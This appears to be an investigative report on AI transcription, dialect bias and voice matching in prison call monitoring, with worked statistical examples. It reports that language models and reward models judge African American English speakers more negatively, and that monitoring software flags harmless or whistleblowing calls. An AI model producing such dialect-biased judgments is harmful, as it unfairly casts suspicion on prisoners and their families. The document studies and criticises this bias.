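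Grammar causes a different kind of error. Sentences that omit "is" or "are", or that use habitual "be" for something a person does regularly, don't fit the word patterns the software relies on. Martin and Tang found in 2020 that systems from Google and Mozilla made more errors on habitual "be", and on the words around it, than on other uses of "be". For instance, software may transcribe "be comin'" as "became", which turns a regular action into something that happened once.

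Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied one feature of pronunciation, a dropped consonant, and one of grammar, a missing "is" or "are". They ran 10,036 stretches of speech by 223 people through five speech recognition systems and compared stretches that contained the first feature, the second, both or neither. The audio came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews recorded between 1966 and 2019.

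The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole stretch of speech more than the dropped consonant did. The dropped consonant mostly caused errors in the word it belonged to, and its effect on the overall rate was small and statistically significant in only one system. When both features occurred together, their effects were additive, although the results do not rule out a moderate interaction. Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the extra errors associated with either feature.

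The result for dropped consonants is less certain than the one for missing verbs. Mojarad and Tang used software to decide whether a speaker had dropped the consonant, and it agreed with one human listener 64 percent of the time and with another 41 percent. The listeners agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time. Misclassified words would tend to hide a real effect. The only version of Whisper among the five systems was the smallest English one, so the results may not carry over to current commercial products.

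The errors linked to pronunciation and those linked to grammar probably both stem from the training data. Martin reported in 2022 that three features of AAE, habitual "be", "ain't" and "done" for a completed action, were rare in four widely used speech collections. One was Switchboard, the set of calls between strangers on which recent models reached error rates of 10 to 12 percent. Those rates are therefore a poor guide to how the same models would handle a call in AAE. AAE is also scarce in written training data. According to research that Mojarad and Tang cite, it makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in open collections for training language models, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English.

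Adding more AAE to the training data helps. Chang and colleagues describe a project that used a dialect classifier to find AAE in a large body of recordings and then trained on it, which reduced the gap in error rates by 38.5 percent. Whether a vendor could narrow the gap by training on its own archive of calls depends on how accurate the transcripts are.

### The dispute over recording quality

Some of the measured gap may come from differences in microphones and rooms. In the 2020 study, the Black speakers came from CORAAL and the white speakers from a separate collection, Voices of California. If one collection has poorer sound, errors caused by bad audio will appear as a racial difference. Scott and colleagues note that Li and colleagues raised audio quality as a confounding factor in 2024.

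Comparing identical phrases or matching speakers by age and gender doesn't remove differences in sound quality, because the recordings still come from different collections. After Chang and colleagues matched their clips, the AAE recordings still scored 2.29 out of 5 on one automatic measure of sound quality, while the mainstream ones, made with white speakers in a soundproofed booth, scored 3.00.

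Comparisons within one collection avoid much of the problem. In 150 CORAAL clips with hand-counted dialect features, Chang and colleagues found that clips with more AAE features had more errors, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61 for the four main models. The effect of the missing verb in Mojarad and Tang's study also comes from CORAAL alone. These comparisons are imperfect because CORAAL spans several cities and five decades of recording equipment. The Pacific Northwest recordings are more uniform, and the gap there was 5 percentage points instead of 16, but the speech was also much easier to transcribe.

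Poor sound probably explains some, but not all, of the gap reported in 2020. The remedy depends on how much each cause contributes, because poor sound requires better phones and inadequate training data requires better data. Comparing error rates among callers in one jail would remove most of this uncertainty, because they share the same phones.

### Spanish speakers and other accents

The results for Hispanic speakers of English conflict. In the Pacific Northwest study, Chicano speakers had the highest average error rate of the four groups, 23 percent. Amazon's system got 13 percent of their words wrong, compared with 7 percent for white speakers. In the Fair-Speech recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had about the same error rate for Hispanic and white speakers (2.9 and 2.8 percent), and Whisper-large-v3 had a lower rate for Hispanic speakers (5.6 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for white speakers).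 "Hispanic" is an ethnic category that includes many people without a Spanish accent, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Harris and colleagues that also covered Chicano English and Spanglish, which mixes Spanish and English. The systems did worst on women who spoke minority dialects. That is a concern for prison calls because software also transcribes what relatives say.

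Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. Many said they change how they speak to make voice technology work, for example by exaggerating their pronunciation. A prisoner talking to his mother on the phone has no reason to do that, and the monitoring system can't prompt him to repeat himself.

Gaps in error rates between accents have not reliably narrowed as speech recognition systems improved. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared standard American or British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate. Most of these accents were those of people who spoke English as a second language, and AAE was not among them. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points.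 It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had begun to widen again.

A new release can also be much worse for some speakers. On one set of short sentences, error rates for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 percentage points from one system in the series to the next, which came from a different developer. Rates for standard American English changed far less. A monitoring vendor that replaces its speech recognition could therefore improve its transcripts on average while making some callers' transcripts far worse, and no one would notice without checking each accent separately.

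### Court reporters and the human reference

Even careful human transcripts of African American English (AAE) can contain many errors, so they may be a poor standard for judging the software. Jones and colleagues (2019) played recorded AAE sentences to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, whose certification required at least 95 percent accuracy. The reporters got about 83 percent of the words right and made a mistake in about two of every five sentences. When asked to paraphrase the sentences, they often showed that they had not understood them.

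De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, cite this as an example of the material harm that speakers of AAE face outside linguistics. Transcribers' mistakes also make machine errors harder to measure. Suppose a caller says "he don't be there", meaning that he isn't usually there, and the transcriber writes "he won't be there". The WER then counts an error if the software gets the sentence right, and no error if it makes the same mistake as the transcriber. Poor reference transcripts can therefore make the software look worse or better than it is.

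CORAAL is less exposed to this problem because its student transcribers worked specifically on the dialect and a linguistics graduate student revised their work. A jail or vendor that hired ordinary transcribers to check its system might get reference transcripts that are wrong for a large share of AAE sentences. Software trained on such transcripts would also learn the transcribers' mistakes. An investigator who plays the recording to check a flag may mishear it in the same way, particularly with the machine's transcript on the screen.

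### The same message in two dialects

Even a perfect transcript would preserve the speaker's dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues gave language models 100 excerpts from CORAAL transcripts and asked whether each contained any of five features of AAE grammar. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on and using instructions it had generated itself, found 98 percent of the features that a linguist had marked, and 85 percent of its detections were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did much worse. So a program that receives only the words can often detect that a speaker uses AAE, and the dialect may affect its output even if no one intended that.

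Early evidence of dialect bias came from software that detects offensive posts. Abdullah and Orji (2026) report in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* that Halevy and colleagues showed in 2021 that such software systematically rated posts in African American English (AAE) as more toxic than posts with the same meaning in standard English, and that standard methods for removing bias did not fix the problem. One cause, Cunningham and colleagues explain, is that people who don't know AAE may label harmless expressions as offensive in the training examples, and the classifier then learns from those labels.

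Hofmann and colleagues (2024) extended this work to large language models with a method borrowed from research on human prejudice. They took pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in standard English, and asked a model to describe the person who would say each. They then compared how probable the model found various adjectives after each version:

q = log P(adjective | AAE text) − log P(adjective | standard text)

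A score of zero means the dialect made no difference. A positive score for "lazy" means the model associates laziness more with the AAE version. Because both versions have the same meaning, the researchers can attribute the difference to the dialect.

Most of the models tested linked AAE to traits more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that researchers had recorded from people since the 1930s. The same models were comparatively positive when the prompt named the person's race. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback reduced the hidden association, and feedback training widened the gap between models' statements about Black people and their responses to the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to one possible reason. It reports that the models that score answers during such training were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on AAE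 texts and often preferred the mainstream version.

In 2026 tests, Abdullah and Orji repeated the method on ten downloadable models and still found the effect. They used 260 tweets and asked about the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Averaged over negative adjectives, the score for AAE was +0.154, meaning a negative adjective was about 17 percent more likely. The score was positive in nine of the ten models for neighbours and in all ten for roommates. For tenants, the average was only +0.032, or about 3 percent.

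These differences are small, and not all of them look like prejudice. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect text with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue, the scores also changed, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. For roommates, AAE made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely, so some of the change may reflect a model's general difficulty with unfamiliar text. But the probability of the negative word usually rose more than that of its opposite, and some words changed a lot, with "shady" becoming 74 percent more likely for an AAE-speaking neighbour.

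In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits, from 1 to 5. One version in each pair was in African American English (AAE). When the models rated each tweet separately, they tended to rate the AAE version as less articulate, less polite and more aggressive, though most of these differences were small to moderate. When the models saw both versions together, the differences generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase.

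Verus ION and some other systems rank calls, and the result matters for any that do so by having a language model compare transcripts. Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Further training reduced it for some traits and increased it for others, and telling the model to be fair worked in many cases but not reliably.

Whether the effect has shrunk since 2024 is unclear, because the newer studies used different models, questions and measures. It still appeared among the models tested in 2026, though those are smaller or older than the best models now available.

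These results also don't transfer directly to calls. The tweets preserved AAE grammar exactly, while speech recognition often rewrites it as standard English. This could hide the dialect from the program that analyzes the transcript, but it would also misquote the caller. It could also produce garbled sentences that the program rates as more suspicious than either dialect. A keyword search would ignore grammar, but the slang chosen for its list could have a similar effect.

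### Small differences at a single threshold

As an invented example, suppose a program scores every call and flags those above 70. Scores for harmless calls in standard English follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Concerning calls average 75, with the same spread. The program adds 3 points to any call in African American English, whatever its content. Each group of speakers makes 100,000 calls, of which 100 are truly concerning.

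| | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning calls flagged | 69 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Harmless calls flagged | 2,273 of 99,900 | 4,452 of 99,900 |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Precision | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Three points is less than a third of the usual variation between calls, and an investigator reading individual scores would never notice it. Yet it nearly doubles the number of AAE speakers whose harmless calls the program flags, because few harmless calls score above 70 but many score just below it, and three extra points move many of those above the threshold. With the extra points, the program also flags ten more concerning calls, along with about 2,200 more harmless ones.

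An agency that responds to complaints about false flags by raising the threshold for all calls could cut their number sharply but leave AAE speakers with a larger share of those that remain. At a threshold of 80, the program would wrongly flag about 135 harmless calls in standard English and 346 in AAE, raising the ratio of AAE to standard English false flags from 2.0 to 2.6. It would also catch far fewer of the concerning calls in both groups.

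## How a transcript becomes a flag: keywords, risk scores and language models

After software transcribes calls, the monitoring system has to pick out the ones an investigator should see. The systems that prisons use or have requested do this in three main ways, and one product may combine them.

| Design | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Transcript and a list of words | Calls that contain a listed word | Flags innocent uses of the word and misses new slang |
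| Risk score and link analysis | Transcript plus records about the caller and the people called | A number for each call, or a map of who phones whom | Flags people for their past or their acquaintances |
| Language model | The whole transcript | A judgement or summary in words | Reads a plan into a joke, a quotation or a vague remark |

### Keyword lists

The Intercept (2020) reported that Verus started as a keyword search, which LEO's own staff ran on transcripts from Amazon's service. Investigators can set an alert on a word to flag new calls as they come in, or search older transcripts for it, according to LeoTech's *Verus Featured in Sheriff & Deputy Magazine*.

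A keyword search can find only the terms on its list, and LEO's embedded investigators write much of that list. It covers weapons, contraband, gangs, assaults and suicide, among other subjects, according to Route Fifty's *AI on the line*.

Officials gave Francescani some examples of the slang. An AK-47 is a "stick" in Alabama prisons and a "tube", "mower" or "chopper" elsewhere. Methamphetamine is "ice" or "mylar" in the South and "glass" or "window" in Los Angeles. Some prisoners call synthetic marijuana "no show" because it doesn't show up on a drug test. This slang could be out of date within a year, and nearly all of it is ordinary words. A caller might also say "no show" about a witness who missed a hearing, and a keyword list that includes "window" to catch methamphetamine deals will also flag complaints about a draughty window.

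Longer keyword lists flag more harmless calls. Suppose each word on a list turns up innocently in one call out of 500. With 20 such words, about 4 percent of harmless calls contain at least one of them. With 100 words the figure is 18 percent, and with 300 it is 45 percent. These figures assume that the words turn up independently, but in practice some would occur together, which would lower the percentages. Investigators keep adding new slang, so the false positive rate rises unless someone also deletes old entries.

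Searches for some ambiguous words mainly flag one group of callers. Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski found that officials in Suffolk County sometimes searched for "mara", which can mean a gang or a group of friends. They had reason to, since the full name of the gang MS-13 is Mara Salvatrucha, and the county's sheriff has said that monitored calls between a woman and her jailed boyfriend helped break an MS-13 case. But the search also flags Spanish speakers talking about their friends. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that police in the county had a history of wrongly labelling Latino men as gang members. A reviewer who expects gang talk may take a harmless "mara" as confirmation.

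Emails and contracts from eight states also show agencies using Verus to search calls for the Spanish word for lawyer. The word's meaning is clear enough, but almost everyone in jail has a good reason to say it. If a man awaiting trial tells his wife what his *abogado* advised, the call is not normally privileged, because the lawyer isn't on the line. An investigator who reviews the flagged call could therefore learn part of the man's defence.

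In a flyer from the spring of 2020, LEO Technologies gave a rare look at actual matches by quoting seven flagged calls beside the keywords that flagged them. In three of the seven, the person outside the jail spoke the matching words. Three of the quotations differ slightly from their keywords. "Disease in here" matched a man saying "that disease is in here", "might have corona" matched "You might have the coronavirus?", and "kill him" matched a sentence containing "kill them". The search may tolerate small differences, which would recover some calls that transcription errors would otherwise hide but would also add accidental matches. Or the machine transcript may have had the words slightly wrong, and someone at LEO may have corrected the quotations.

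### Risk scores and link analysis

A keyword search checks only whether a word is in the transcript, whereas a risk score combines several weak signs. In December 2025 the federal Bureau of Prisons asked companies what they could offer for its 120 institutions. It wanted risk-based scoring and link analysis as well as transcription, according to Correctional News. The software was supposed to identify coded language and signs of gang or terrorist activity, among other things, according to Starbridge (2025), a service that tracks government contracts. The bureau also wanted to connect calls with its other intelligence data, according to its notice in SamSearch's *RFI Artificial Intelligence (AI) Translation* (2025). The announcement of LEO's contract in May 2026 mentions transcription, translation, search and analysis but not scoring, so it is unclear whether the bureau bought that part.

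No vendor appears to have published the formula behind its scores. A common type of score adds up weighted signs and converts the total, *s*, into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

In an invented example, *s* starts at −5. The program adds 1.2 if the call contains a listed drug word, 1.5 if a suspected gang member also phones the same number, and 0.8 if the caller has broken prison rules before.

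| Call | s | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None of the signs | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| Drug word only | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| Gang-linked number and past rule-breaking, no drug word | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| All three signs | −1.5 | 18.2% |

The caller in the third row has said nothing suspicious, yet he scores nearly three times as high as the man who mentioned drugs. His score is based on his record and his acquaintances, which an investigator who sees only the number can't tell. The caller can't lower it by being careful about what he says. The higher score might still be defensible if calls to gang-linked numbers really are more often criminal.

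Link analysis can work without the words of a call. The software draws a map in which people and phone numbers are points and calls are the lines between them. This can show that two prisoners who claim to be strangers phone the same number every day, but not why they do. The number might belong to a drug supplier, a bail bond agent or a relative of both men.

These maps also grow quickly. Suppose a suspect phones 10 numbers, and two other prisoners phone each of those. If each of those 20 prisoners phones nine further numbers, the map includes another 180 people outside, who may never have heard of the suspect. LEO told Missouri's prison department that Verus could help identify gang members by flagging "patterns of behavior among inmates and their associates", according to Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski. The system that ICE is seeking would go further and combine voices, video and detention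 records to reconstruct what a detainee did, Kimery reported.

### Language models and the Securus pilot

The worst fault of a keyword list is that it ignores context. A language model given the whole transcript can usually tell whether "ice" means frozen water or a drug. The Defense Department wants something like this for its prison complex at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which holds more than 650 people. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon exploring AI to monitor military inmates' phone calls* (2026) describes a request for software that interprets phrases in context and notices when callers start using new slang for a drug or a crime. Officials also asked for "agentic" AI, meaning software that can plan and make decisions from an instruction.

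Software that detects new slang would partly solve the problem of outdated keyword lists. But it has to look for familiar words used in unfamiliar ways, and families often use words that way in nicknames and private jokes.

The model that has drawn the most attention belongs to Securus, which began building it in 2023 from its recorded calls. Prison Phone Justice reported in December 2025 that one version drew on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. By then Securus had been piloting a broader version for about a year, in places it would not name. The company says the software can analyse video calls, text messages and emails as well as phone calls. Its president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review that the model could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", so that staff could step in much earlier. Human agents review what the software flags and decide whether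 to act.

Securus says it has helped stop human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity. Scripps News noted that the company gave no specific example of AI's part in this, and Securus named no case that the new models had found. No results from the pilot appear to have come out since. The model may still work, and a company might keep quiet about a live investigation. But after a year of use, Securus could have published the number of flags and the share dismissed by reviewers, without identifying anyone.

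Rights advocates say that staying on the line after the warning is not consent to having the call used to train an AI model, and Prison Phone Justice thinks most prisoners don't know that their calls could be used this way. Bianca Tylek of the advocacy group Worth Rises also objects that Securus doesn't pay prisoners for their data and charges them for the calls while collecting it.

Securus could answer that courts already treat the warning as consent to recording, and that how a company uses a lawful recording is a separate matter. In 2021 it told Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski that it was committed to protecting its users' civil liberties, but that was two years before it began building these models.

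I think the advocates have the stronger argument. Prisoners and relatives who hear the warning learn that staff may listen, and can avoid certain subjects. But they have no reason to suspect that their conversations will help build a commercial product, and nobody offers them a way to keep their calls out of the training data.

### Why intention is harder to detect than a word

Anyone with the recording can check whether a caller said "gun", but his words are only indirect evidence of whether he is contemplating a crime.

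People often repeat what others have said. In one call on LEO's flyer, a man in the Suffolk County jail told someone that other prisoners were saying they would cough on the guards if the virus got in. LEO's caption describes this with the verb "declare". In another call, a man in Alabama who was afraid of the virus said that prisoners planned to kill anyone who caught it. Both flags could have been useful to staff, but the men were passing on what others supposedly intended, and a system that attaches the risk to the caller would treat them as suspects.

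Even a person can find it hard to tell whether an angry threat is serious. In October 2019, a man in the Suffolk jail said that if he had to stay past November, he would kill the judge, the prosecutor and his own family when he got out, and added that he meant it. Many people say such things in a rage and never act on them, but a few do. Officials were still investigating when Francescani reported the call. The flag seems right because someone had to look into the threat, but it doesn't establish that he was planning anything.

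A transcript sometimes leaves out the decisive evidence. LEO's chief executive told Francescani about a video call in which a 16-year-old girl, suspended from school, said she would go back to "even the score". Her words alone were ambiguous, but investigators who watched the video saw that she was holding a pistol. Conversely, if a caller raps a verse about shooting someone, the transcript will be full of what look like first-person threats, because it leaves out the melody and probably has no quotation marks.

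Callers who are planning a crime and know about the software will try to sound dull, but so will nervous relatives. In the Prison and Jail Innovation Lab's *The New Panopticon* (2022), Destiny Moreno, whose brother was in prison, described conversations full of long pauses and vague answers, because either of them might say something that would get the call flagged. She often didn't ask him to explain a confusing story, in case a small detail put him under extra scrutiny. In 2020, volunteers who work with prisoners told The Intercept that they were wondering whether to use code words for coughing. A model that treats evasive talk as a warning sign will therefore flag some people who are evasive only because they fear being monitored.

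This makes it hard to train such a model, or even to tell when it is right. A classifier learns from examples that someone has labelled with the correct answer. Suppose a prisoner seems to be arranging for a friend to throw drugs over the fence, and staff watch the yard for a week and find nothing. He may never have meant it, or he may have dropped the idea, moved the plan to a contraband phone or noticed the extra guards. The records look the same in all four cases, so two careful people could label the call differently, and a prevented crime can't be told apart from a false alarm. A vendor could count the quiet week as a success in any of these cases.

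Asking what a caller said, rather than whether he was contemplating a crime, is a much narrower question and would be easier to label. For example, two people listening to the same call can probably agree on whether he asked someone to bring drugs into the jail.

### Labels from past investigations

The most readily available labels are disciplinary reports, prosecutions and lists of suspected gang members, all of which come from investigators' past work. Securus does not appear to have said which labels it used, so the problem with such labels is an inference about any model trained on them, not a finding about Securus's product.

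Suppose two housing units each make 10,000 calls a month, including 100 about a real crime. Staff distrust unit A and listen to 20 percent of its calls, but to only 5 percent of unit B's. If the calls they hear are representative and they recognise every crime, they will record 20 in unit A and 5 in unit B. The unheard criminal calls, 80 in unit A and 95 in unit B, go into the data as harmless. A model trained on these records will estimate that unit A's calls are four times as likely to be criminal, although the true rates are the same.

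The model's scores then affect the next round of labels. If staff follow the scores and listen to unit A four times as much as unit B, they will again find four times as many crimes in unit A, and the new records will seem to confirm the old ones. If they listen only to the highest-scoring calls, they may stop listening to calls from unit B altogether.

Removing the unit from the data wouldn't solve this, because a model can pick up the same pattern from slang, names or the language people speak. If Lipton is right that Latino men in Suffolk County were mislabelled as gang members, a model trained on the county's gang lists would learn to associate the way they talk with gangs. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, warned in 2020 that the Securus platform in New York's state prisons could automate racial profiling, Route Fifty reported. Labelling a random sample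 of calls would break the feedback loop, but it would mean paying people to listen to thousands of mostly innocuous conversations.

### From gangs to coughs and clean cells

Agencies have also changed what they use the software to find. When Suffolk County's sheriff asked the federal government for $700,000 towards Verus, his office called it a key tool against gangs and violent crime. Emails that Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski obtained show that the office also used it to find contraband mobile phones. Deputies circulated a regular brief on prisoners whom the system had flagged for illegally collecting unemployment benefits. These are real offences, but they are not the ones used to justify scanning up to 600,000 minutes of calls a month.

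In the spring of 2020, LEO began selling Verus to find sick prisoners. LEO's chief executive, Scott Kernan, called it a tool for "medical surveillance" and told The Intercept of trials in Georgia's prisons, in jails in at least seven Alabama counties and in or near San Bernardino, California. Verus flagged thousands of calls for keywords such as "cough" and "infection". Shilpi Agarwal, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, pointed out that everyone was talking about the virus, so a mention of it was little evidence that someone was ill. In one of the calls on LEO's flyer, the person outside remarked that people in the neighbourhood might get shot for sneezing, which had nothing to do with anyone's health in jail.

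A search for mentions of illness also catches complaints about how a jail handles it. The Suffolk prisoner who told his father that the jail was hiding an outbreak, and talked about contacting the media, used much the same words as a man describing his symptoms. Stephanie Krent of the Knight First Amendment Institute said such cases show how these tools can identify people who speak out about abuse or want to become whistleblowers.

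Officials in Calhoun County, Alabama, collected calls in which prisoners vouched for the jail's cleanliness. These calls would be very weak evidence in a lawsuit, because a search for praise returns praise however dirty the jail is and leaves out the complaints. LEO's chief operating officer, James Sexton, nevertheless presented the idea as a selling point in an email to the jail in Cook County, Illinois. He wrote that the Alabama sheriff expected the calls to help him fend off civil claims by "inmates and activists". Cook County had been interested in detecting self-harm, but it turned Verus down as too expensive.

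Kernan had told The Intercept that what prisons do with flagged calls is "purely out of our control", and that he knew of no case of retaliation. LEO is closer to these decisions than his answer suggests. It can't dictate what a sheriff does, but its staff help to write the search lists, some of them received the report on the Suffolk call, and one of its executives advertised the Calhoun search to another jail.

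An agency can easily change the purpose of its monitoring because it already has the recordings. It adds a word to the keyword list or, with a language model, writes a new sentence of instructions, and it can often search old calls too. Some new purposes are easy to defend. The New Orleans sheriff, Michelle Woodfork, said the system she is buying from Bancroft Global would help find deputies who smuggle contraband and give her office information about criminal networks, WRNO reported.

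### The agencies' defence

Kevin Catalina, the undersheriff who helped run the Suffolk programme, said that Verus had prevented suicides, uncovered human trafficking, and helped prevent and solve violent crimes. He said that keywords let his staff focus on calls that "meet specific objectives", and that every prisoner knows about the monitoring. Officials elsewhere described cases to Francescani. In Jefferson County, Alabama, a prisoner complained on the phone that a trafficked woman in California was too far away for him to control, and said he wanted her brought back. Officers intercepted her at a hotel in Birmingham and charged the man's associate. Another Alabama prisoner told his wife how to dissolve Suboxone, a drug for treating opiate addiction, and paint it onto postcards.

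These accounts come from the agencies and the company, and nobody has compared them with the false flags from the same searches. If they are accurate, they show that keyword searches can catch people who describe a crime outright, as both men did. They are much weaker evidence that software can recognise a crime someone is only thinking about.

Suicide prevention is the strongest part of the defence. LEO counted 88 incidents in 2019, and company officials told Francescani that alerts had prevented dozens of attempts over two years because staff could arrange counselling within minutes or hours. A false flag also does less harm here, provided that the prisoner is offered a conversation with a counsellor and not put in isolation.

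LEO Technologies defends the COVID-19 searches in a similar way. The company says prisoners are often afraid to tell staff about health problems in case of retaliation, but speak more frankly to family and friends. That may well be true, but the software then reports their conversations to the same staff they were afraid to tell. Moreno's brother hid his symptoms even from her because he feared being sent to a quarantine building with no running water or working phones. David Fathi, who directs the American Civil Liberties Union's National Prison Project, told The Intercept that jails should stop charging sick people for medical care if they want them to come forward.

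Krent's objection to monitoring that protects a jail's reputation doesn't apply to preventing suicides, which is a legitimate purpose. The suicide cases are a good reason to search for talk of suicide, but not for compliments about the floors, even though the same software can do both.

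## Voice matching and three-way call detection

Prison phone systems also use voice matching, which compares voices to establish who is speaking, and three-way call detection, which tries to identify when the person outside connects someone else to the call. Neither analyses what callers say, so transcription errors don't affect them, but each depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. Both are older than the software that analyses transcripts, and a Florida regulator has investigated three-way call detection in unusual detail.

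### How a voice becomes a score

Voice matching begins with enrolment, when the system takes a sample of someone's voice. At New York's Sing Sing prison, a counsellor gave John Dukes a sheet of phrases and told him to repeat them into a phone or lose his phone access. This took a minute or two, and Dukes told The Intercept that nobody explained what it was for. Some people may not know that they have been enrolled. Securus's 2019 contract with Alachua County, Florida, provided for "a covert voice print enrollment process".

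The software turns the sample into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that reflect features such as pitch. Securus has said that it keeps these numbers on its computers in Texas and not the audio clips behind them, the Associated Press (2019) reported. When a new call comes in, the software makes a second list from the voice on the line and calculates how similar the two are. Vendors treat their formulas as trade secrets, but a common method scales each list to the same length and adds up the products of the matching numbers:

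similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

If a voiceprint had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), a call that yielded (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against it, and a call that yielded (1, 0) would score 0.6. Real voiceprints may contain hundreds of numbers. Because of colds, bad lines, whispering and short calls, the same person never produces exactly the same list twice, so the system needs a threshold score above which it treats two voices as the same person's.

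A voice-matching system makes a *false match* when it treats two people as the same speaker, and a *missed match* when it fails to recognize the same person in two recordings. Raising the similarity threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. Which error harms callers depends on how the jail uses the system. When the jail checks PINs, the system flags any voice that doesn't match the PIN's owner, so a missed match can make an honest caller with a sore throat look suspicious. When an investigator searches for a particular voice, a false match implicates the wrong person. A threshold strict enough for searches could therefore overwhelm the jail with false PIN alerts.

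Even a PIN check can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose prisoners make 1,000 calls a day, 20 of them on someone else's PIN, and the software fails to recognize the caller's voice in 3 percent of the calls made on the caller's own PIN. It will wrongly flag about 29 calls a day, along with the 20 made on someone else's PIN.

### Searching a whole archive

A PIN check compares a voice with one voiceprint, while a search may compare it with tens of thousands. The Intercept found in 2019 that US prisons and jails held at least 200,000 voiceprints. New York had enrolled about 92 percent of its nearly 50,000 prisoners, and its archive could hold more than 20 million recorded calls.

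If the false match rate for a single comparison is *f*, a search through *N* voices that all belong to other people will produce *f* × *N* false matches on average. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, if the comparisons are independent. The table uses an invented false match rate of one in 1,000.

| Comparison | Voices compared | Average false matches | Chance of at least one |
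|---|---|---|---|
| One caller with one PIN | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One voice with everyone in a large jail | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| One voice with New York's enrolled prisoners | 46,000 | 46 | Almost 100% |
| One voice with 20 million recorded calls | 20,000,000 | 20,000 | Almost 100% |

A vendor can set a stricter threshold for searches. To average less than one false match among 46,000 voiceprints, the vendor would need a false match rate below one in 46,000, which would make the search miss more of the calls on which the person really spoke. If the system shows only the best match, that match will still be the wrong person whenever the real speaker never enrolled.

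The voices in a prison archive may also be harder than average to tell apart, because almost everyone in a men's prison is male and many come from the same few cities. A false match rate measured on a mixed group of men and women would probably be too low for a men's prison, because male and female voices are easy to distinguish.

The last row of the table matters most to people outside prison. Officials in New York and in Pinal County, Arizona, confirmed to The Intercept that their systems can search other calls for the voice of someone a prisoner has phoned. New York said it attaches no names to these voices. Securus advertises such searches as a way to learn which other prisoners are talking to the same person. Suppose a woman spoke on 200 of the 20 million calls. At the invented rate, a search would return those 200 along with about 20,000 calls involving other people, so she would appear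 to know prisoners all over the state.

### What a score of 83 percent means

In 2019, Sergeant William Pailes of Fort Bend County, Texas, reviewed the day's calls that Securus's Investigator Pro had flagged because the voice didn't seem to match the detainee whose PIN was used. The software put the probability that the voices belonged to certain other detainees at 83, 79, 55 and 45 percent, according to The Appeal's *Prison Tech Company Is Questioned for Retaining 'Voice Prints' of People Presumed Innocent*.

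Pailes said his office was considering sending such calls to prosecutors, and that the jail should share them when asked. He acknowledged that defence lawyers could challenge a match that was only probable. The Appeal's original report doesn't support The Next Web's 2026 claim that he had sent the recordings anyway.

If the four scores were accurate probabilities, one or two of the matches would be wrong on average, and the match at 45 percent would more likely be wrong than right. The chance that all four were right would be only 16 percent if the matches were independent.

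There is also little reason to take them at face value. A score measures how alike two voices sound to the software. The probability that they belong to the same person also depends on how many other people could have been speaking:

odds that the match is right = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often the software gives such a score to two samples from the same person than to two samples from different people. Suppose it is 500. If a camera shows that the caller was one of five men, all equally likely, the odds for each start at 1 to 4. The score raises the odds that the match is right to 125 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. If the caller could have been any of 2,000 people, the odds start at 1 to 1,999, and the same score gives a probability of only 20 percent.

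A vendor could build an assumption about the number of possible speakers into its score, but it would have to check the result. For example, about 83 of every 100 matches scored at 83 percent should be correct. None of the three news investigations into Investigator Pro reports such a check, or a measured error rate on phone calls for the whole prison population or any group within it. Securus advertised "pinpoint voice accuracy" to Pinal County, a phrase that does not specify an error rate.

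Error rates could well differ by group. Speech recognition makes more errors on unfamiliar dialects, and by analogy, a voice-matching model trained on few speakers of a dialect may be worse at telling them apart. The size of any such difference in prison systems is unknown.

Officials have nevertheless used voice matches to support criminal charges. In Alachua County, an officer wrote that Investigator Pro had reported a "high probability" that a prisoner had made numerous calls on other people's PINs. The man faced nine felony counts of fraud and impersonation, and pleaded not guilty. The officer said he had separately recognised the voice. His opinion carries more weight if he formed it before he saw the name the software suggested. The calls allegedly went to the man's girlfriend, his mother and a bail bondsman. If so, the numbers dialled are better evidence of who was speaking than the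 software's score.

### Verus Voice AI and the people outside

LEO Technologies launched its own voice-matching product, Verus Voice AI, in July 2026. Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse*, based on the company's press release, describes software that alerts investigators when a caller's voice doesn't match the PIN used. Qualified staff must review each finding before anyone acts on it.

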